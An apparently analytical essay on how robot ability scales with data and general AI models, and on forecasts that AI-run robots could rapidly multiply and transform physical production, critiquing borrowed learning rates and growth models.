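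The variety of robot data seems to matter more than the quantity. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that a robot's performance with new objects and in new places followed an approximate power law in the number of objects and places it had trained on. Wright's law has the same mathematical form. Adding demonstrations with the same objects and places produced no clear power law. For one task, arranging a computer mouse, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object.

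Video of people working with their hands is easier to collect than recordings of robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view, then on a small amount of matched human and robot data (about 50 hours from people and 4 from robots, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026)). On average, the robot completed 30% of a task with 1,000 hours of video and 71% with 20,000.

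If the shortfall from full completion follows a power law, those two figures imply that each doubling of the video cuts the shortfall by about 18%. Reaching 0.90 would then take about 750,000 hours of video, and reaching 0.99 would take almost 2 billion. Two points are too few to establish the curve, but they show how much video the last few percent could require if developers relied on video alone.

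*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) used a more controlled design. It kept the robot data, the amount of training and the demonstrations for each task fixed, and raised the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal steps. Real robots did better on four tasks after each increase, with 20 trials per task.

Tasks that need precision are much harder to learn from data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 simulated robots, some of them to push a square peg into a hole. They found that

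failure rate is proportional to N^(−a)

where N is the number of demonstrations. With a gap of 10 millimetres between peg and hole, a was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With a gap of 4 millimetres, a was 0.19, and halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many. Their formula also has a limit, at about 2.4 millimetres for this task, that no amount of data can get past. A camera on the robot's wrist lowered the limit, as did better demonstrations, so some of the barrier was in the equipment.

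None of these studies gives a rate that a forecaster could apply to robots in general. The review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that controlled studies are still rare and have not established any universal exponents. Real-robot success rates usually come from tens or hundreds of trials, so each point on a curve is uncertain. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that most known laws don't describe a robot that keeps learning new tasks after deployment.

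Many studies measure prediction error instead of success to avoid the cost of physical trials. In a form of hindcasting, *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters and picked the one that best predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. But a forecast of prediction error is useful only if lower error means that robots perform better, and the evidence on this conflicts. *EgoScale* found that prediction error strongly predicted how well real robots did, whereas Xu and colleagues found that the error in copying an expert's movements did not reliably track success.

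### Whether robot data are scarce

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that a lack of data will slow robots down even if other AI advances quickly. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but no such stock of robot movements exists. Practice is also harder for robots. A language model can easily attempt a maths problem millions of times, but a robot has to move real objects and sometimes breaks them. Google once ran a room of robot arms that practised around the clock, and later closed it.

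The robotics company Generalist disagrees. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had recorded 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, much of the data comes from wearable pincers that record a person's small movements and what the person sees. About 250 people working 40 hours a week could produce 10,000 hours of data weekly, so a well-funded company can make up much of the shortage by paying for it.

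By April 2026 the collection had passed half a million hours, and Generalist reported the results of its next model, GEN-1. On several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, models without this pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. Each result took only about an hour of data from the robot itself.

The company chose the tasks, and says that not every task it tried reached 99%. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row, which rules out a failure rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, if the company didn't select its best run. By the same calculation, the 86 T-shirts it folded in a row rule out only a rate above 3.4%. A factory that handles thousands of items a day might need a failure rate lower than either of these limits.

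The amount of data needed for each new task is also falling. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that could attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar, it succeeded 59% of the time on average, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data. These results weaken the claim that a robot needs a large dataset for every job. They don't show how much general data it would take to cover all jobs, including those that need more precision or touch than a pair of pincers records.

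### A general AI model as the robot's operator

Robot data would matter much less if, as *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues, an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot, because operating a robot remotely is such a job. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery with remotely controlled machines. The machines were therefore good enough for skilled work, given a competent operator.

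A reader who commented on the Inference Magazine article made a similar point about training. People can control an unfamiliar robot fairly well after only hours of practice, so an AI that needed vast amounts of robot data would be less capable than a person.

This comparison leaves out the years a human operator has already spent handling objects. The argument also shows only that AI with all of a person's remote skills could run robots, not that progress in writing, mathematics or programming brings the skill of judging when a grip is about to slip. Binder expects both kinds of skill to come together, since remote work includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also says current systems are not close to being able to do everything.

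*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) considers how fast such ability could spread among robots. Developers now mostly customise a model for each type of robot, which takes a lot of work. A general model runs in a data centre and could control any connected robot, so one update could improve many different machines at once, without new motors or sensors. Isola expects that delays between commands and unreliable control can be overcome, but says both are limits for now.

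### What happens when general models control robots

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests by the AI company Anthropic in which several models controlled simulated and real robots. When the models had to direct a simulated arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. The researchers paused the simulator while the models were thinking. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could give fewer than one.

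The models did much better when they supervised a trained VLA. The combination still did worse overall than the VLA alone, though the best models helped with tasks that the VLA couldn't do.

Two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts with no robot-specific training for the test. The best of 40 publicly listed robot models, all trained for such work, succeeded in 19.3%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, with the same controls, reached 0.9%.

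Astra's lead came from tasks where the hard part was knowing what to do. It arranged blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while the best trained model did so in 4.7%. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which a trained model did 59% of the time. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained models did not.

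Much of Astra's weakness turned out to come from the software connecting the model to the arm. In November, Wang, Dang and colleagues (*JustRUA*, 2026) changed that software but kept the same model and simulated robot. They let Astra keep all the images from an attempt, stopped each motion after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, gave it distance estimates and let it run code to calculate positions. On a sample of 111 attempts, its score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, and its full success rate rose from about 22% to 43%.

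A general model's performance on robot tasks at release can be a poor measure of what it can do. Published scores improve over time because models get better and because people find better ways to use them, and the gains from better use may run out sooner.

The improvement was expensive. Each attempt cost at least $12.53 in model use for about 20 seconds of arm movement, or more than $2,000 per hour of movement. That price could fall quickly, but it is currently too high for ordinary work. Yu and colleagues found a cheaper compromise in the charger experiment. Their large model processes the scene once for each short sequence of movements, and a small trained action head then produces the sequence. The robot gets its next movements in about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

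Showing Astra a demonstration lowered its overall success in Zhang and colleagues' test, and Wang and colleagues found no clear gain. Generalist's model, which had trained on physical data, did learn from one demonstration. A general model can't yet learn as much by watching as a human operator can.

Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, looked at why Astra fails. Across 12 benchmarks, they had it state what each movement was meant to achieve, then checked whether the movement had done so. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. Most failures were physical, such as missing a grip, failing to line up two parts or knocking into something. Astra later corrected 58% of the failed movements analysed. Attempts without a failed movement succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for those with one or two. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) describes the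 same gap between understanding a task and carrying it out reliably.

### Hands and touch

Better control can't make up for everything a robot's body lacks. Inference Magazine quotes comparisons of human and robot hands from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more off the ground in each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can hold 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the most advanced five-fingered hand, can hold 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, has 94.

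A few hands don't represent all robots, and Binder thinks hands matter less than people assume. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People can farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory designed for machines could also attach tools directly to the arm, so nothing has to grip them.

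These replies are good reasons to expect that simple hardware can do a lot of useful work. They are weaker evidence that it can do all physical work, since a person using a split hook still has another hand, a sense of where their arm is, and much experience.

Poor touch already slows robots down in tests. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had general models stack bowls with real arms. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a wall or nothing. The weaker models often let go of a bowl they were already holding. The better ones learned to check by lifting, which made up for the missing sense but took extra movements.

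The UK research agency ARIA funds work on some of the missing hardware. Three of its projects are developing new touch sensors, and others are developing artificial muscles or ways to use fewer gearboxes. If these projects succeed, they will change what robots can do through new hardware rather than a software update.

### AI as a robotics researcher

AI can already help people who know little about robots work with them. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees who were not robotics experts work with a robot dog. The team with access to Anthropic's model Claude got more done and worked faster.

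Models can also do some of the work of training robot controllers alone. Berman and colleagues gave several models a graphics processor and four hours to train a controller for a legged robot, and the models chose the training conditions and the goal. Newer models generally produced better controllers for a four-legged robot, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the ground.

Inference Magazine argues that the need for physical tests will slow research on robot control. An AI that invents a better way to train language models can test it on a computer, but a better way to control a robot eventually has to be tested on a robot.

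Comparing robots takes more trials as they become more reliable. To have an 80% chance of telling a robot that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time, researchers need about 2,300 trials of each. Yu and colleagues' best robot took a median of 114 seconds to plug in the charger, so one robot would need about 73 hours to test each version, not counting the time to reset the scene. A hundred robots could test each version in under an hour. Money can therefore shorten this delay, as it can with data, but it can't shorten a test of whether a touch sensor survives a month of hard use.

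Simulation replaces some of these tests. Wang and colleagues compared about twenty versions of their software without using a physical robot, though at Astra's prices one full round with the final version would cost about $1,400. Skills learned in simulation also sometimes transfer to real robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. Generalist found that its GEN-1.5 model could copy a simulated demonstration with a real arm, although its pretraining data included no simulated examples.

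But success in simulation may not carry over to real robots. Leet and colleagues note that simulators may leave out details such as sagging arms, slight differences in camera angle and settings that drift over time. When Zhang and colleagues moved Astra from simulation to real arms, it repeatedly gave unsafe commands that damaged the equipment, and they stopped testing after 33 recorded trials.

AI researchers could improve the simulators too, which would ease the bottleneck. Inference Magazine accepts this, and expects very capable AI to reduce the number of physical prototypes without eliminating them. No one seems to have measured how much AI speeds up robotics research, so forecasters have the least evidence about this route.

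### Measuring robot ability over time

Leet and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate of progress in robot ability. They tested nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released from July to October 2026, on six tasks with a pair of real robot arms. Each version of a model had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for finishing part of a task. The best scores were 45–48%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record scores gives a doubling time of 53.9 days, with a 95% range of 36 to 60.

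This is very fast, but it can't continue for long, because scores can't go above 100% and one more doubling would take the best score from 48% to 97%. The models also rarely got stuck and mostly ran out of actions, so part of the trend comes from the models becoming more efficient. They hardly improved on one task. In 180 attempts to stand up bottles that were far from the robot, the models' best versions got one bottle upright six times and never got two. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own.

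Leet and colleagues modelled their analysis on work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long human experts take, and that length can keep doubling for years. Leet and colleagues track a score instead, and doubling it from 24% to 48% doesn't mean that a robot can do jobs twice as long. Comparing the two doubling times therefore wouldn't show whether robots are catching up with AI on computers or falling behind.

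Other measures are no easier to compare.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a task completed per hour by the fastest general model, real arms | 12.4 (July 2026) | 54.4 (September 2026) |
| Model cost per step, cheapest general model | $2.36 (July 2026) | $0.38 (September 2026) |
| Astra's score on RoboDojo, with different software | 29.7 (September 2026) | 50.3 (November 2026) |
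| Success on Generalist's chosen tasks | 64% (November 2025) | 99% (April 2026) |
| Time for Generalist's robots to fold a box | 34 seconds (November 2025) | 12 seconds (April 2026) |

Each row shows large gains within a few months, which is good evidence that robot software is improving quickly. But the gains come from different robots, tasks and teams, and in two rows the company that built the robot chose the test. The fastest general model was not the cheapest, so a buyer couldn't have had both of the first two gains. That model completed 54 steps an hour, which is still over a minute per step, on jobs such as putting one object into a safe.

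A robot's speed relative to people is also a poor guide to its general ability. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) reports that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds in August 2026, faster than the human record. An engineer at a Beijing robotics centre told Yicai Global that the better results at that event came from improvements across the industry, including sensors, motors and reducers. Robots can be far ahead of people at running and still be far behind them at plugging in a charger, because the two tasks depend on different skills.

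The number of hours a robot works between failures, or the hours of robot work that customers pay for, would be a better guide to when robots will replace workers. There seems to be no public series for either. Shipment figures are no substitute, because a robot bought for demonstrations counts the same as one that works every shift.

Even so, AI was much better at computer work than at controlling robots. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was producing original proofs of long-standing open problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots run by general models couldn't reliably put a cap on a pen at the time.

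The real-arm scores cover only four months, which is far too short a record to extrapolate. In a forecast four years ahead based on four monthly changes, uncertainty about the true rate contributes 12 times as much variance as future shocks do, according to the random-walk error formula.

Using AI's rate of progress on computer tasks wouldn't solve this, because nobody has measured how the two rates are related. Researchers could start by timing people on physical jobs that take from a few seconds to a whole day, then record each year the longest job that robots complete in half of their attempts. The results would be in the same unit as METR's, and a few years of data would show whether a doubling in one usually comes with a doubling in the other.

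## Forecasts that AI will soon transform physical production

Nobody has measured how closely progress in robots follows progress in AI. To estimate when robots will take over factory work and how fast production could grow afterwards, forecasters have instead used rates from chemicals, solar panels, computer chips, national accounts and fruit flies.

*The Industrial Explosion* borrows most openly from other technologies' rates of progress. The research organisation Forethought published it in May 2025 as a rough note for feedback. Its central idea is that once AI can run factories, robots can build factories that build more robots. The robot workforce could then grow as fast as factories could make it, and faster still as robots got cheaper.

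### Why physical work would come later

Forethought expects AI to automate mental work before physical work. The tasks in a field such as AI research vary less than physical tasks do, people have already recorded much of this work in documents, and an AI can do it without handling physical objects.

Forethought also expects physical production to accelerate more slowly than AI. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of robots takes years. Forethought estimates that the underlying technologies also improve at different speeds, with AI chips doubling their computing power per dollar about every two years, AI algorithms doubling in efficiency every year or less, and robot costs halving every one to four years. The range for robots comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year and later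 estimated a fall of 40%.

Forethought also posted the note on a forum, where readers questioned many of its numbers. One reader of *The industrial explosion* pointed out that since 2008 chips had taken closer to four or five years to double their computing power per dollar, and a co-author agreed. At that pace, chips improve no faster than robots, and the gap between AI and robots comes from algorithms and the time it takes to build things.

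Forethought divides the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so it can advise them. Output could rise about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, better planning would triple output, and office workers who lost their jobs would double the manual workforce. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and make more robots. In the third, tiny machines take over, because small things are faster to build. The tenfold estimate is inferred from the gap between average and top workers and firms. Another reader noted that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, which leaves AI less to improve there.

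### How long the first doubling takes

Forethought estimates how long robots would take to double in number, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to control them. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added value worth about 48% of its buildings and equipment. If all of that went into new factories, the total stock of factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, so Forethought estimates a year or less.

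The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the better workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in a few weeks. It then halves the estimate, again arriving at about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

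Both methods assume that all output is reinvested in growth. A co-author acknowledged in the comments that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that keeping this share would make each doubling take five times as long. Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix gives "a few years" for the real world. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years.

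### The table of learning rates

If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so Forethought assumes that the growth rate doubles. The forecast therefore depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve a robot's cost. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data on this for robots, and lists figures for other industries instead. Four rows of its table use data from Nagy and colleagues, and three use *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of research productivity. The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm.

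| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2–10 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Robots | 1 | ARK Invest |

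Forethought concludes that robots will probably double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. In Wright's law, this corresponds to an experience exponent between 1 and 0.2, or a fall in cost of 50% to 13% per doubling. Forethought takes this slope from a reference class that covers nearly the whole economy. Its range is narrower than those in the table, where three rows go up to ten doublings. Wind turbines, at 14 doublings, fall outside every row.

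### Research effort in place of production

The three rows from Bloom and colleagues don't measure production. They come from a model in which

growth rate of productivity = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of productivity, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For productivity to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow β times as fast. So β is the number of doublings of research effort that go with one doubling of productivity, and the number of units made doesn't enter the formula.

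The 2017 working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* shows that 0.2 is the growth rate of research effort, about 7% a year, divided by that of chip density, about 35% a year. But chip makers increased production far faster than research. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cumulative production of transistors grew by 0.58 a year in log units, so density doubled about once for every 1.7 doublings of cumulative production. Measured against production, Moore's law is typical of the technologies in the hardware row.

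Forethought notes the difference in a footnote and assumes that research spending on robots will double whenever the number of robots does. In the chip industry, each doubling of production came with only about 0.12 of a doubling in research effort. At that ratio, the whole economy's figure of 3 would become 25 doublings of production. AI might push the ratio the other way, since the number of AI researchers could grow without waiting for more robots. The table therefore can't be used without a forecast of robot research.

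### The robot figure

The only row about robots implies that their cost halves with each doubling of production. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) uses ARK's learning rate of roughly 50% to forecast that in 2025 industrial robots would cost less than $11,000 each, a fall of 50–60%, and that sales would reach 3.4 million, up from about 380,000 in 2017.

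The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts just over 600,000 robot installations in 2025, less than a fifth of ARK's forecast. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the market at $16.7 billion. Divided among the 542,000 robots IFR counted in 2024, that is about $31,000 each, nearly three times the price ARK forecast.

Weak sales don't fully explain why the price forecast was wrong. Cumulative production nearly doubled between 2017 and 2025, so a 50% learning rate should have cut the price almost in half. The two prices may cover different things, and the mix of robots and the value of the dollar both changed, but these differences would have to be very large to hide a drop that size.

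ARK's figure is close to the learning rate implied by the federation's old quality-adjusted price index. A quality-adjusted rate may be more suitable than an unadjusted one for robots that build robots, because a more capable arm also builds faster. But this particular rate is probably too high for robots whose output grows quickly.

### A billion times more robots

Forethought then uses the borrowed rates to estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. If 5% of the sunlight powered robots as efficient as people, it could support 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 per person. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought published the note, so total production would have to rise a billionfold, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

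Forethought's slow, middle and fast cases cut the doubling time by a factor of ten for every five, three or one orders of magnitude of production. Starting from one year, this brings the doubling time to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The formula is

final doubling time = starting doubling time × F^(−w)

where F is the factor by which production grows and w is the experience exponent.

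The table repeats the calculation with three exponents that Lafond and colleagues measured, and shows how long robots would take to reach the limit. If the doubling time shortens smoothly as robots multiply, they would take T × (1 − F^(−w)) / (0.69 × w) years, where T is the starting doubling time in years. The last column shows how much cumulative production grew over each product's record.

| Exponent taken from | w | Final doubling time | Years to reach the limit | Growth the record covers |
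|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 1 year | 30 | – |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 12 weeks | 16 | 600-fold |
| Photovoltaics | 0.38 | 3 hours | 3.8 | 330,000-fold |
| DRAM | 0.68 | 24 seconds | 2.1 | 8-billion-fold |

The final doubling time depends far more on the exponent than on any other input. It is about 300,000 times longer with the exponent for wind turbines than with the one for DRAM. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, the final doubling time would only double. With the photovoltaic exponent, the final doubling time is about 3 hours. It would be about 6 hours if robots could use 1% of sunlight instead of 5%, and 15 hours if experience with the five million industrial arms in use counted too, because production would then have less far to grow. Halving the photovoltaic exponent, as the evidence on wartime production and batteries would suggest, would raise it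 to about a week.

The slope matters this much because it is an exponent on a factor of a billion. Raising w by just 0.1 makes the final doubling time eight times shorter. The time needed to reach the limit is much less sensitive, ranging from two to 16 years, because most of it is spent on the early doublings, before learning has had much effect. A slope taken from another technology can therefore give a rough estimate of when robots could become extremely numerous, provided the initial doubling time of one year is right, but not of how fast they would be multiplying by then.

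Most experience curves haven't been observed over a range this wide. For about two thirds of the 51 products Lafond and colleagues studied, cumulative production grew less than tenfold over the period recorded. Only the records for DRAM and transistors cover a billionfold increase. They show that an experience curve can hold over that range, but both products are information hardware, which improves unusually fast.

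### Limits, plateaus and smarter engineers

A doubling time of 24 seconds is also far too fast for machines that have to dig up and refine their own materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which makes a similar case for robots doubling within months, notes that some of the fastest-growing organisms take longer. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in under ten minutes, and duckweed, a floating plant, in under 48 hours. Forethought thinks machines that can rebuild an economy could double every few days or weeks at most, since fruit flies double in days and rats in about six weeks.

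A reader objected that evolution has no reason to have found the fastest possible design, so fruit flies can't set a maximum speed. A co-author agreed but added that the real limit could also be slower, because fruit flies can't build an economy. Animals are also poor guides because they eat complex molecules that other organisms have made. One reader estimated that making a kilogram of industrial equipment from ore takes around 100 megajoules, compared with about 1 for an animal growing on food. Typical equipment uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so it would take four months to three years to use as much energy as making its replacement requires. Duckweed, which makes its own food from sunlight, shows that a much faster system is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one out of metal.

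Another reader noted that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, and wind turbines about half a year. A factory that ran only on today's solar panels therefore couldn't double in much less than a year, even if making everything else took no energy. Others replied that thinner panels or fusion could remove this limit, but that is a claim about future technology, not learning rates.

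The longest exchange was about whether AI would change the slope. One reader argued that a superintelligent engineer would learn more from each robot than a human does, so costs would fall faster per doubling. A co-author replied that learning ten times as much from every robot would give a one-time gain, equivalent to having ten times the experience, and leave the slope the same. With the photovoltaic exponent, that gain would cut costs by a factor of 2.4.

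The reader then asked what would happen if ten-year-olds ran a robot company. The co-author thought that their costs would stop falling early, and accepted that human engineers might also reach a plateau that AI could go beyond. The reader added that the price of firewood probably stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years while output rose enormously, until people mechanised logging. The co-author eventually conceded that AI might learn along a permanently steeper curve. Neither had data, but the reader proposed comparing the slopes of the learning curves of car companies with stronger and weaker engineering teams.

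Forethought's main caveat is that its calculation covers robots but not the factories, machines and infrastructure they need. If one of these gets cheaper more slowly and nothing can replace it, it will hold back the rest, as the slowest-improving part of a product does. To justify the borrowed slope, Forethought would need data on production costs for robots and the other equipment over several doublings of output.

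### A forecast without a learning rate

As discussed earlier, Binder argues that an AI with every remote skill could operate robots. He also estimates the speed of growth without using a learning rate. He starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment. From both sets of tables, he can calculate how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the work and all output went into building more capacity.

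Using tables for 402 industries in 2017, Binder finds that, with no improvement in technology, an automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no workers for extra factories, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

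Binder's result undermines the central role that Forethought gives to the robot's learning curve. Most of the capital in the automated economy would be in power plants, buildings and machinery. Robots and computer chips would make up such a small part that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. For the same reason, free robots wouldn't make the economy double much faster, and a doubling time of hours would require every major kind of equipment to become thousands of times cheaper.

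Binder's companion piece, *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, adds that the US economy couldn't grow at this speed immediately, because it makes too little machinery and metal and too many consumer goods. Machinery output could double within months. Utilities output, mainly electricity, would take 4.3 years to double, because power plants are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. Running all equipment around the clock would cut this to 2.4 years. Allowing for construction delays and some growth in consumption, Binder expects energy output to take about four to five years to double the first time and about half that the second time.

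This forecast takes its growth rate from the US economy's input-output accounts. It borrows only the assumption that AI that can do all thinking work will also replace workers in mines, foundries and building sites, which the accounts can't test. Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, but that economy still had human workers. A better test would be a complete supply chain, from ore to finished machine tool, that ran for a year without human workers. Until one exists, the fairest verdict may be that of the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. They thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

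### Models in which slow sectors hold back growth

Binder argues that people would move into the tasks that machines can't do. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Economists who model automation often reach more cautious conclusions, because a sector whose productivity lags behind takes a growing share of total cost.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models the automation of physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks easy for people, such as picking up a cup, can be very hard for computers. In the model, computers can take over a task once there is enough computing power to do the work of everyone who does it. World computing power for AI starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22% a year. Computers automate the model's cognitive task after 11.5 years and its physical task after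 about 92.

The 80-year gap follows from an assumption that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. Each factor of ten adds 11.5 years. If computing power doubled every year instead, the physical task would take about 27 years. The model links AI to physical work only through this exchange rate, so the forecast relies on a borrowed causal link whose strength is a guess. Researchers could measure the rate by recording how much computing robots need per hour of useful work across many jobs. The model also leaves out the cost of building the robots.

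Physical work slows overall growth until computers take it over. In the model, output grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of computing and physical productivity. If the weights are equal, and computing grows by 20% a year and physical productivity by 1%, output grows by 10.5%. This is still several times today's growth rate, so slow progress in physical work holds back explosive growth but still allows very fast growth. Physical work would be a harder limit if extra thinking could not make up for a lack of it at all.

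*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. Firms collect data as they produce, and the data let them automate more tasks. Although each extra piece of data helps less than the last, output becomes infinite within a finite time if firms also keep investing in machines. Otherwise, growth stays finite. The photovoltaic row in the robot table is similar, since it would reach infinity after 3.8 years if nothing ran out. The model borrows only the general pattern that more data always leads to more automation. Evidence on robot data supports this pattern for some tasks, but progress can become very slow on tasks that need high precision.

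Bottlenecks can also disappear. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's population, wages and machinery all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, land rents would have risen sharply, but they stayed almost flat because coal had replaced wood and farmland as a source of energy. A model with a fixed slow sector would not have predicted this, and a forecaster in 1750 would have had no growth rate to use for coal and steam.

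### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks AI will more likely than not have this ability within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that AI never gains it.

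Their disagreement is partly about when a trend can be extended. Cotra asks whether, once robots are good enough and production doubles every year, forecasters should extend the trend as they do for solar panels and batteries. The curve would have the same shape, but robots would have their own growth rate. Lee agrees that production is very predictable once it has begun to scale up. If humanoid output doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, it would pass 100 million a year in about 13 years. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to that many robots, so the two hardly differ about speed, but they do differ about whether today's humanoids are the start of the trend, because Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are not good enough.

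Lee bases his pessimism on a different reference class, robots that worked but spread slowly. He reported on Starship, which used small delivery robots on a university campus. The robots seemed ready to go everywhere, but six years later they had not. Driverless cars handled 99% of situations a decade ago, and the last 1% took far longer than people expected. Lee takes his expected rate of deployment from these two cases, which he chose because he had covered them as a journalist. A fuller list would also include machines that were adopted quickly, such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners.

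Lee also worries about repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker, however fast its price falls. Unit prices don't reflect durability, so a learning rate borrowed from solar panels, which mostly don't move, would miss this problem. Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds. Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve and a count of how many people the AI supply chain still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions. Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair.

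### Forecasts from the solar curve and from AI

Companies that advise investors tend to borrow more freely from the history of other technologies. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* applies the shape of the solar and battery cost curves to robots, attributes falling robot prices to the same causes, and expects robots that build robots to strengthen the effect. Its main evidence is that one leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. Those figures match Unitree's, but Unitree's production cost fell by only 15% over the same period. Similarly steep falls in production costs at several companies would support the comparison with solar.

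ARK has also applied Wright's law to AI. In remarks published by the brokerage Interactive Brokers, an ARK analyst describes humanoids as about 200,000 times as complicated as driverless taxis, but says AI hardware and software are improving fast enough to make them achievable without waiting decades. A factor of 200,000 is almost 18 doublings, which would take about nine years if ability doubled every six months and 35 if it doubled every two years. This forecast depends on robots improving as fast as AI. To support the forecast, ARK would need to show that robots' ability on a fixed set of physical jobs has risen in step with AI computing power.

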